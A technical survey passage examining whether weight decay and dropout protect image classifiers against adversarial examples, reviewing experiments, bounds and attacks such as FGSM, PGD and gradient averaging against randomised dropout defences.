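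Donhauser and colleagues' explanation is consistent with the scaling account. When the penalty is weak, training maximises the smallest margin in the training set, which forces the classifier to spread weight over many irrelevant inputs. A stronger penalty favours a large average margin, which the classifier can reach with fewer inputs. This lowers the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which determines how much an L∞ attacker can do. Shrinking all the weights together leaves that ratio unchanged. Simulations support the explanation, but the researchers present it as a conjecture, and a true rule with only one relevant input favours concentrated weights. Their proofs rely on the exact formula for the worst-case attack, so they do not carry over directly to networks with hidden layers.

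## Weight decay as the only defence of a deep network

No exact formula gives the worst-case attack on a network with hidden layers, so researchers have to attack the trained network or calculate an upper bound on how far its outputs can move. In such experiments, strong weight decay made some small networks harder to fool, mostly on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 network with decay of ordinary strength had no robust accuracy.

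### First tests on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest changes that would make an MNIST classifier misclassify all its training images. The table gives the average size of these changes, measured as the root mean square change per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of units in the layer, so their values of λ are not comparable with those in other papers.

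| Classifier | Decay strength λ | Test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on 400 autoencoder features | 0.000001 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Increasing weight decay 10,000-fold slightly more than doubled the change an attacker needed to fool the linear classifiers, but it also nearly tripled their test error. Szegedy and colleagues did not vary λ for the networks with hidden layers, so the table can't show what decay does for a deep network. It confirms that low test error alone gives no protection, because the network with layers of 100 units had lower test error than the best linear classifier but was slightly easier to fool.

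Decay also affected how well adversarial examples transferred between classifiers. Examples made for the linear classifier with the weakest decay raised the training error of the one with the strongest decay only from 21.2% to 22.7%. When examples made for the classifier with the strongest decay were tested on the one with the weakest, the error was 71.9%. Part of this difference arose because the changes were more than twice as large in the second case.

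Goodfellow and colleagues tested L1 weight decay on a deep maxout network and found that a penalty of only 0.0025 kept it from fitting its training set well. They reported no error rate under attack for the networks with L1 decay, so the test doesn't show whether such decay would have protected a network that trained successfully.

They attribute the poor fit to weight decay overestimating what the attacker can do, and argue that this problem is worse in a deep network. Suppose two hidden units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The attacker can shift either unit's weighted sum by 0.2, but no single change shifts both by that much. For example, adding 0.1 to both inputs shifts the first unit's sum by 0.2 and leaves the second's unchanged. An L1 penalty counts the two shifts separately, as if the attacker could cause both at once.

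Another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues bears indirectly on L2 decay, which is equivalent to training with random input noise in linear regression, though not exactly in a maxout network. They trained a maxout network with random noise of +ε or −ε on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without noise and 17.9% with adversarial training. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so resistance to it transfers poorly to attacks.

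Looking back in 2018, Goodfellow judged that sufficiently strong weight decay eventually makes a model robust because the weights become small enough, but that clean accuracy then becomes "relatively bad". He added that such claims depend on the problem. The linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues fit this description, although shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not move the decision boundary.

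### A small network on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues made a more favourable case for decay in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with 184,800 parameters on CIFAR-10, using L2 decay with λ = 0.001. They compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has 32 layers and about 250 times as many parameters.

This comparison does not isolate weight decay, because the small network also appears to have had adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues describe training for 50 passes through clean data and then 200 passes with PGD examples at a budget of 8/255, and they present two small networks, one with decay and one without, as products of this procedure. Both used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class to slightly below 1. The effect of decay is the difference between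 these two networks, since the difference from Mądry's network also reflects size, depth and other details of training.

Under PGD, Mądry's network was more accurate at budgets up to about 40/255, five times the usual budget. The small networks did better beyond that point, but this is weak evidence in their favour because the attack could not make full use of a larger budget. It took 20 steps of 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel at most 40/255 from its random starting value.

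Weight decay itself contributed little. At budgets below 16/255, the small network with decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate under PGD than the one without. The largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. At budgets above 16/255, the network without decay did better, though accuracy at those budgets had fallen to about 15%.

One test swapped randomly chosen pixels, treating the red, green and blue values separately. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network with decay classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for Mądry's network and 15.4% for a normally trained network with the same architecture as Mądry's. When fewer than about 11% of the values were swapped, Mądry's network was more accurate than the small one.

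Weight decay probably explains only part of the gap at 26%. Galloway and colleagues report that it helped at every level of swapping, but most when less than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the values were swapped, and 26% falls outside both ranges. The test also measures resistance to noise rather than to an attacker, because nobody searches for the most damaging swaps.

The saliency map attack searches by calculating how strongly each pixel affects the score of a target class, then setting the most influential pixels to their maximum value, two at a time, until the network predicts that class or the attack reaches its limit. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when Galloway and colleagues targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images.

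| Largest share of values changed | Mądry's network | Small network with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 58% | 52% |
| 3% | 81% | 69% |
| 4% | 86% | 81% |
| 5% | 89% | 88% |

Ten images are too few to establish a difference. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the 1% test on 100 images, the success rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They reported no saliency results for the small network without decay.

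Galloway and colleagues argue more broadly that engineers can't foresee every attack and that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change it uses, so a method that improves generalisation overall should be a safer choice. The pixel-swap results give this argument some support, but they come from a network that had both kinds of training. Galloway and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiments, in which shallow networks with strong L2 decay came closer to Mądry's network under L∞ attacks than several other published defences did.

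### Decay of ordinary strength

Most engineers choose λ for clean accuracy, and weight decay at that strength may give no protection against the standard attacks. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They tried decay strengths of 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.001 and kept 0.0005, which gave the best clean accuracy on validation images. The network classified 89.24% of clean test images correctly, but none under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, either by AutoAttack or by its cross-entropy version of PGD alone.

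This result does not rule out a benefit from much stronger decay. The network also had batch normalisation in every layer, so smaller weights there would not make the output less sensitive. Batch normalisation can also make a network easier to attack. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer network of the same family on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at a budget of about 2/255. Accuracy under this attack was 52.9% without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it.

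### Larger images

The same paper contains the best evidence that decay alone can protect a network with hidden layers. After finding that decay cancelled the effect of image size in linear classifiers, Galloway and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ReLUs on enlarged MNIST digits. They reused the decay strengths chosen for the linear classifiers and attacked the network with 100 small gradient steps.

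| Image width in pixels | Decay strength λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | None | 97.95% | 66.7% |
| 56 | None | 98.19% | 53.2% |
| 56 | 0.01 | 97.62% | 87.9% |
| 84 | None | 98.27% | 47.6% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 96.99% | 87.9% |

Without weight decay, the network became easier to attack as the images grew. With decay, accuracy under attack was the same at both larger sizes and 35 to 40 percentage points higher than without it. Decay lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points at 56 pixels and 1.3 points at 84.

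Removing the unused directions that copied pixels create can explain at most part of the improvement. Decay must also have changed how the network used the original pixels. A network that treated all copies of a pixel alike would be exactly as vulnerable as the corresponding network for 28-pixel images, so its accuracy under attack would be about 66.7%, well short of 87.9%. Galloway and colleagues attribute the effect to the rescaling of the loss.

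Weight decay helped even when one hidden layer had batch normalisation. At 56 pixels it raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.22% to 96.23%. The output layer had no normalisation after it, so smaller weights there could still rescale the loss.

The attack in these experiments was mild, with a budget of a tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, or about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation. Enlarged digits also lack the extra detail of real high-resolution photographs.

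### A bound from the layers' spectral norms

A mathematical bound avoids the problem that a stronger attack might succeed. Szegedy and colleagues derived one from the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If the input to a layer changes by δ, the layer's output therefore changes by at most

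‖Wδ‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖₂

The next layer can stretch this change by at most its own spectral norm, and so on. For a network with K layers and logits z(x), this gives

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂, where L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this inequality holds. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the L2 norm of the change in the logit vector. So if the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least g, no L2 attack with a budget below g/(√2 L) can change the prediction.

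For practical networks the guarantee is usually tiny. Szegedy and colleagues calculated spectral norms between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their product is about 790,000, even before counting the normalisation layers. With a lead of 10, the formula guarantees the prediction only against changes shorter than about 0.000009, in the units of the network's input.

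A network with a large L may still have no small adversarial changes, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but positive inputs pass through the two layers unchanged.

### Why an L2 penalty controls the bound loosely

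The sum of squared weights in a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. The squared spectral norm is only the largest term in this sum, so an L2 penalty limits the spectral norm without determining it. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has the same L2 penalty as one with a single singular value of 10 and 99 of zero, but their spectral norms are 1 and 10. If two networks each had eight layers, one using the first matrix and the other using the second, their bounds would differ by a factor of 100 million.

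Decay strong enough to guarantee a small spectral norm can also destroy the signal. Limiting only the sum of squares guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 only if that sum is also at most 1. In the matrix with 100 equal singular values, each would have to fall from 1 to 0.1. Every layer would then shrink its input tenfold, even though its spectral norm was already 1.

### Controlling sensitivity directly

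Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound instead. A spectral penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² acts only on the largest singular value, so a layer can keep many useful directions while its most extreme one shrinks.

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, go further and push all the singular values of a layer towards 1. After each training step, the method applies the correction

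W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

where β is a small positive number. This changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which is higher than s if s is below 1 and lower if s is slightly above 1. With β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 rises to about 0.54 and a value of 1.2 falls to about 1.15. Ordinary decay would reduce both. The correction thus holds the bound near 1 without shrinking the signal at every layer.

Galloway and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. Cissé and colleagues tested their networks with weak single-step attacks, which a network can resist by becoming less linear without moving its decision boundary away from the data. A low Lipschitz constant also means little by itself, since dividing all the logits by a number greater than 1 lowers it without changing any prediction. Controlling the Lipschitz constant directly protects a network only if the logits stay well separated while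 the constant remains small.

Some methods therefore penalise an estimate of the margin, in which the scale of the logits cancels. For an L∞ attacker and a wrong class j, the estimate is

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed a method that applies the linear margin formula to the network's slope at x. Brooks and colleagues tested several versions of it. The best had 49.26% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss but only 0.13% under AutoAttack, a gap large enough to suggest gradient masking. During training, the method treats the formula's denominator as a constant to save computation, so the weight updates do not directly reduce the network's sensitivity.

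A method called DyART, which needs more computation, finds a nearby point on the decision boundary and calculates how the margin changes with the weights. Brooks and colleagues measured its accuracy at 72.81% on clean inputs and 33.24% under AutoAttack. They suspect the improvement comes from calculating more accurately how the margin changes with the weights. Adding only the search for boundary points to the method that needs less computation left its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0%.

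### Small-norm networks that remain fragile

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that, for some datasets, networks that fit the data with small weights are easier to attack than others that fit it. Weight decay favours small weights, so it is not a natural defence for these datasets. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained with the logistic loss and no explicit decay.

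A preference for small norms arises in this setting anyway. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but earlier theorems show that their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here N(x) is the network's output, y is 1 or −1, and θ contains all the weights and biases. The result assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Very weak decay explicitly adds a similar preference for the smallest parameters that achieve a good fit. The theorems do not cover strong decay, which can stop the network from reaching the required outputs.

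An example shows why a small norm can be harmful. The training set has 100 examples in 100 dimensions, half in each class. Each example is 10 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. Two networks, each with 100 hidden units, one per example, output exactly 1 or −1 on every example.

| | Robust network | Small-norm network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each hidden unit's weight vector | 0.2 | 0.1 |
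| Bias of each hidden unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |
| L2 change that flips a training example | At least 5 | At most 2.83 |

The negative biases in the robust network keep the other 99 units well below their activation threshold, while in the small-norm network those units sit exactly at the threshold. Adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates of the opposite class therefore activates 50 of the small-norm network's units by 0.04 each, which lowers its output from 1 to −1. The gap between the networks widens with dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands changes of up to 50, while the small-norm network's output still changes sign at 2.83.

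The general theorem covers m nearly perpendicular training examples of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If both classes have a fixed share of the examples, a change of length proportional to √(d/m) flips the network's classification of every example. The same change, apart from its sign, works for all the examples and for every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width. A robust network also exists, for which the change must have length proportional to √d.

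Vardi and colleagues checked the result on random data with up to 1,000 dimensions, including training sets much larger than the theorem allows. For at least 92% of the training examples, the network's output was at or close to the minimum, and one small change to the inputs flipped the classification of all these examples. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 hardly affected the size of this change.

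These results concern training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends them to new examples and shows that the same network can generalise well and be fragile. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. When the number of training examples exceeds k by a logarithmic factor, the small-norm solutions classify new examples correctly with high probability. But changing an input by an amount proportional to √(d/k) is enough to flip nearly all of these classifications, even though another network with the same low test error withstands changes proportional to √d.

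The robust network and the small-norm network differ in how many clusters affect the output near a given input. The robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, and biases keep all but one inactive. The small-norm network responds to changes along every cluster centre at once, much as a linear classifier does, so an attacker can combine small movements along k directions into one effective change.

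The attacker's change in Frei and colleagues' theorem is a sum of the cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. Weight decay removes fragility in directions that the training data don't use, but this change lies in directions that the data use and the network needs for classification. Weight decay can't eliminate the weights in these directions without reducing accuracy, and a preference for small norms makes the network spread its response over all these directions.

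## Dropout used only during training

Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends, so the finished network always gives the same prediction for the same input. In most tests, such a network has been about as easy to attack as one trained without dropout. This is probably because dropout trains a network to cope with random changes, which do far less damage than changes an attacker chooses.

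### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose that random noise moves each of a linear classifier's d inputs up or down by ε, with equal probability. The average shift in the score is zero and its variance is ε² Σ wᵢ², so the typical size of the shift is

ε‖w‖₂

An L∞ attacker with a budget of ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, by the dual-norm rule, while the noise typically shifts it by about ε‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √d, when all d weights have the same size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the attack can shift the score up to 28 times as far as the noise typically does.

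For example, if all 784 weights are 0.1 and ε is 0.1, random noise typically shifts the score by 0.28, while the attack shifts it by 7.84. The chance that the noise shifts the score even half as far as the attack is below 10⁻⁴², so in practice training on noisy images will never include an image close to the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues add that zero-mean noise often makes an image easier to classify. Besides testing the random sign noise described earlier, they trained a maxout network with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. It misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples, slightly more than a network trained without added noise.

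In a linear model with d inputs and weights w, a change of L2 length r in a random direction typically shifts the score by r‖w‖₂/√d, while the worst change of that length shifts it by r‖w‖₂. The worst shift is therefore √d times the typical random one, whatever the weights are. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change.

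Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a similar result for non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also consider an attacker who can change the input only along m randomly chosen directions. They predict that this attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which is ten times as large if m is 1% of d.

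Fawzi and colleagues checked this prediction on four deep networks, using 1,000 images for each. The average length of the change was within 10% of the prediction in every case, even when m was only 1% of d. So deep networks can tolerate a lot of random noise even though adversarial examples lie very close to the original inputs.

### The noise that dropout guards against

Unlike random sign noise, dropout noise multiplies each input instead of adding to it. It can also be much larger than an attacker's budget, which narrows the gap between how far dropout and an attack shift the score. If every pixel is 1 and inverted dropout keeps half of them, each pixel becomes 0 or 2. With 784 equal weights, this typically shifts the score by ‖w‖₂. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.25 still shifts it by 7‖w‖₂.

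Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, work out what dropout on the inputs protects against in linear regression, logistic regression and related models. They consider an adversary who multiplies each input by a random factor. The adversary chooses each factor's distribution, but the factors must be independent of one another and of the data, lie between 0 and 1/p, and each have mean 1, where p is the probability that dropout keeps an input. They prove that dropout is the most damaging noise this adversary can choose, whatever the weights.

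The proof relies on the loss being a convex function of each factor, meaning its graph never curves downwards. For a fixed mean, the average of such a function is highest when the factor takes only the two extreme values. A factor that is always 0 or 1/p and averages 1 must equal 1/p with probability p, which is inverted dropout. Therefore, no noise this adversary could choose gives a model a higher average loss than dropout does. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to dropout on the hidden units of some networks with one hidden layer.

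A real attacker has more freedom than this adversary. The attacker sees the image and can choose the pixel changes together so that they all push the score in the same direction. Independent factors can't be coordinated this way. The attacker can also brighten a black pixel, which multiplication can't do because the pixel's value is zero.

Unlike weight decay, dropout would therefore never shrink classifier B's unused weights in the earlier 100-pixel example. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 could still use them to shift the score by 0.99.

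### Spreading weight over many features

Dropout may help a network resist adversarial inputs because it encourages the network to rely on many features, so an attacker might have to alter more of them. Whether this works depends on the features and on how much the attacker can change the input.

Spreading the weight can remove weights that partly cancel each other. In the earlier example of two equal inputs, the weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) give the same scores, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. If both inputs are 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the margin against an L∞ attacker is 0.5 for (3, −1) and 1 for (1, 1), the pair that dropout favours. The weights (2, 0) also have a margin of 1, so the improvement comes from avoiding the negative weight. Spreading the weight evenly helps further only against an L2 attacker, for whom the margin is 1.41 with (1, 1) and 1 with (2, 0).

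Spreading weight across inputs hurts when it shifts weight onto weak features. Suppose the first input is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and 100 further inputs are 0.1 or −0.1 with the same sign. In linear regression, dropout adds a penalty proportional to Σ (xⱼwⱼ)². For a given score, this penalty is smallest when every input contributes equally, so each weak input needs ten times the weight of the strong one. L2 decay instead makes the weights proportional to the inputs. The table compares these two solutions with a classifier that uses only the strong input. All three are scaled so that the first weight is 1.

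| Classifier | Each weak input's weight | Size of clean score | L∞ margin | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L2 weight decay | 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| Dropout | 10 | 101 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

All three classifiers are perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.15 flips every prediction of the dropout solution and no predictions of the other two. This budget can reverse the sign of every weak input but changes the strong input by only 15%. The dropout solution's margins are the same at every keep probability below 1.

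In real data, even the strongest features are sometimes misleading, so using many weak ones can improve clean accuracy. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, summarise an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it tends to keep only a few strongly predictive features. In the example above, dropout instead makes the model use many features, including weak ones.

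### Early results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout networks with dropout. One of these networks had a clean error of only about 1%, but it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with an L∞ budget of 0.25, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. The researchers concluded that general regularisation methods such as dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

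This result shows that dropout is not enough to make a network robust. We can't tell from it whether dropout helps a little, because Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the error of a matching network without dropout. An attack with a budget of 0.25 might also be too strong for a small benefit to show.

One explanation of dropout is that it approximates an average of many networks, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested model averaging separately. The paper combined twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of examples designed to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% of examples designed to fool only one. The paper's explanation is that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same change to an image fools most of them.

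In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called dropout a good regulariser but wrote that it "does not seem to offer any adversarial robustness". He noted that many networks in early work on adversarial examples, including those of Szegedy and colleagues, had been trained with dropout. These networks were easy to fool, which supports his view, but a comparison of networks trained with and without dropout is still needed to test it.

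### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without dropout and with several rates of dropout on the ReLU outputs throughout the network. They then switched dropout off and attacked each network with FGSM at L∞ budgets from 1/256 to 64/256.

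The network without dropout correctly classified 89.8% of clean images, 66.3% of images attacked with a budget of 1/256 and 56.4% with a budget of 2/256. Dhillon and colleagues report that the networks trained with dropout performed similarly and were no more robust. Because the test included very small budgets, the attacks are unlikely to have been too strong to reveal a large benefit from dropout.

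The comparison has some weaknesses. The networks with dropout trained for 250 passes through the data, while the one without dropout trained for 150, and their learning-rate schedules differed. FGSM is also a weak attack, so these accuracies probably overstate the robustness of all the networks.

### A benefit from dropping input pixels

One study did find a benefit. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and varied one training or design choice at a time. They attacked each version with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. To save computation, they used one representative image of each digit and targeted each of the other nine digits in turn.

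The attack always succeeded, so the researchers measured how large the changes to the input had to be. The table shows the results for dropout on the input pixels.

| Share of pixels dropped in training | Average L2 change needed | Smallest L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 2.37 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 2.43 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 2.51 | 1.26 |
| 40% | 2.57 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 2.63 | 1.60 |

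Dropping half the pixels increased the average change needed by 15%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in training. When Burkard and Lagesse trained the original network 100 times, the average change had a standard deviation of 0.03, less than a tenth of the increase. The smallest change varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and did not rise steadily with the dropout rate.

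The effect of dropout seems to depend on the layer. Dropout in the fully connected layer, where engineers more often use it, had only a small effect. L1 and L2 penalties on the weights made no significant difference, although the paper does not list their strengths.

The image scaling may have contributed to the benefit. Burkard and Lagesse represented black as −0.5 and white as 0.5, so dropping a pixel turned it mid-grey. Dropout therefore added noise to black pixels too, which it would not do if black were zero.

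The result applies to L2 attacks, where spreading weight is more likely to help, and the paper reports no accuracy at a fixed L∞ budget. The result is also an average over all nine target digits, but an attacker who wants any wrong answer would choose the easiest target for each image and so need a smaller change. The test used only ten images, so it is hard to know how far the result extends even within MNIST.

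Burkard and Lagesse then combined the most promising choices in one network, with 40% dropout on the input and 10% in the fully connected layer. The average change needed to fool it was 2.58, about the same as with input dropout alone. Only about 2% of the smallest adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the new one. This is limited evidence of robustness, because those examples only just cross the original network's decision boundary, and a slightly different boundary can be enough to classify them correctly.

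They suggest that dropout helps because it reduces overfitting and exposes the network to incomplete images. They acknowledge that the overfitting explanation fits poorly with their finding that the number of layers and hidden units had little effect. They also advise against relying on any of these choices as a defence. Hosseini and colleagues report larger benefits from dropping pixels, including under L∞ attacks, but they continued to drop pixels at random during prediction.

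### Network intrusion detectors

The most recent test used software that classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) evaluated about 2,200 configurations of these detectors on a public dataset of normal traffic and cyberattacks. The detectors were neural networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. The attacker knew their weights and used FGSM, PGD or the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps.

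elShehaby and Matrawy compared networks trained without dropout and with a dropout probability of 0.5. They measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Dropout made little difference at any depth. The success rate was slightly lower with dropout in some cases, including the networks with five hidden layers, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

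Other design choices mattered more. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and so were networks that used ReLU rather than either of two smoother activation functions. Using fewer input features also helped, though networks with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30.

Dropout may still have a small benefit even though the intervals overlap, particularly if each interval covers networks with different features, attacks and budgets. Comparing pairs of networks that differ only in dropout would be more sensitive. The attack success rates may also be too low, because elShehaby and Matrawy used only gradient-based attacks and attribute ReLU's advantage partly to gradient masking. They add that such attacks are unrealistic against intrusion detectors, since outsiders rarely have access to the model and the features of real traffic constrain one another.

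## Dropout left on at prediction time

A network that keeps dropout on after training draws a new random mask for every prediction, so it can classify the same image differently on different runs. Researchers have tried to use this randomness to block attacks, since an attacker who designs a change to the image for one mask will face a different one. They have also tried to use it to detect attacks, since disagreement between runs may be a sign that someone has tampered with the image. Both defences work against attackers who ignore the randomness, but attackers who target the network's average behaviour have largely defeated them.

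### Defensive dropout

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, use one drop rate in training and another at prediction time. They first choose the training rate that gives the highest test accuracy. They then fix the weights and raise the prediction rate in small steps, attacking the network and measuring its clean accuracy at each step. They stop when the drop in clean accuracy reaches the largest they will accept.

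The tests of dropout at prediction time used small convolutional networks, with dropout only in the first of two fully connected layers. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was used to make the networks predict chosen wrong classes. The attacker knew the weights and both drop rates, and calculated gradients using randomly sampled dropout masks.

On MNIST, the attack always succeeded when dropout was off at prediction time. A prediction drop rate of 0.1 reduced its success rate to 24.66%. A rate of 0.5 reduced it to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with both drop rates at 0.7, the attack succeeded 43.33% of the time and clean accuracy was 77%, compared with about 80% for the undefended network.

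Leaving dropout on at prediction time lowered FGSM's success rate on CIFAR-10 by only about two points. The attack's success rate was 32.48% against a network without any dropout, 15.87% against one that used dropout only in training, and 13.89% against one with defensive dropout. Most of the reduction therefore came from using dropout in training.

The stronger attack's low success rate is also suspect. The attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so it could turn a 3 into a perfect 7, and it should always succeed if it works properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists the failure of an unbounded attack as one sign that the search has gone wrong. The 13.89% success rate therefore suggests that the attack was getting poor gradients, not that adversarial examples were rare.

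### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues start from game theory. In many games, a player does better by choosing moves at random when the opponent could otherwise predict them. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, drops units at random during prediction but is more likely to keep those with large outputs.

In each layer, the method draws units repeatedly, with replacement. The chance of drawing unit j is its share of the layer's total output:

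|hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

If qⱼ is this share, the probability of drawing unit j at least once in r draws is 1 − (1 − qⱼ)ʳ. The method sets the units it never drew to zero and divides the output of each remaining unit by this probability, which keeps the average output unchanged. The table shows this for four draws on the layer from the earlier dropout example.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
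| Original output | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance on each draw | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of surviving | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Output if it survives | 3.39 | 4.60 | 2.91 | 3.95 |

Inverted dropout with a keep probability of 0.5 would change the second unit's output from 4 to either 0 or 8, with equal probability. Pruning usually changes it only to 4.60. Because pruning disturbs the strongest units least, engineers can add it to a network they trained without it.

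Dhillon and colleagues added pruning to their ResNet-20 and attacked it with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Each prediction was an average over several runs.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| 1/256 | 66.3% | 78.5% |
| 2/256 | 56.4% | 72.7% |

Pruning also raised accuracy by 12.8 percentage points at a budget of 4/256, but lowered it by 5.2 points at 16/256.

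Ordinary dropout gave no such benefit. When Dhillon and colleagues switched it on in a network trained without it, low drop rates made little difference at small budgets, and accuracy fell quickly at larger budgets. Networks that used dropout both in training and at prediction time were no more robust than the original. The researchers suspect that training with dropout makes all the thinned networks compute similar functions, so a change to the input that fools one is likely to fool the others.

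This seems to contradict the results for defensive dropout. One difference is that Dhillon and colleagues' attacker averaged the gradient over several masks before each step. The networks, the attacks and the layers with dropout also differed.

### Noisy gradients and averaging

An attacker who doesn't know which dropout mask comes next needs a change to the input that works on average over all masks. The attacker therefore needs the gradient averaged over masks, and the gradient under a single mask is only a noisy estimate of that average.

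Suppose that, for a given pixel, the gradient is normally distributed over all masks, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 2μ. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and a single mask gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging n masks divides the standard deviation by √n, which makes a wrong sign less likely. The last column of the table gives the attack's expected effect relative to an attack that uses the true average gradient, assuming that the loss is roughly linear and every pixel behaves the same way.

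| Masks in the average | Chance of the wrong sign | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 6% | 89% |
| 100 | Less than 0.0001% | 100% |

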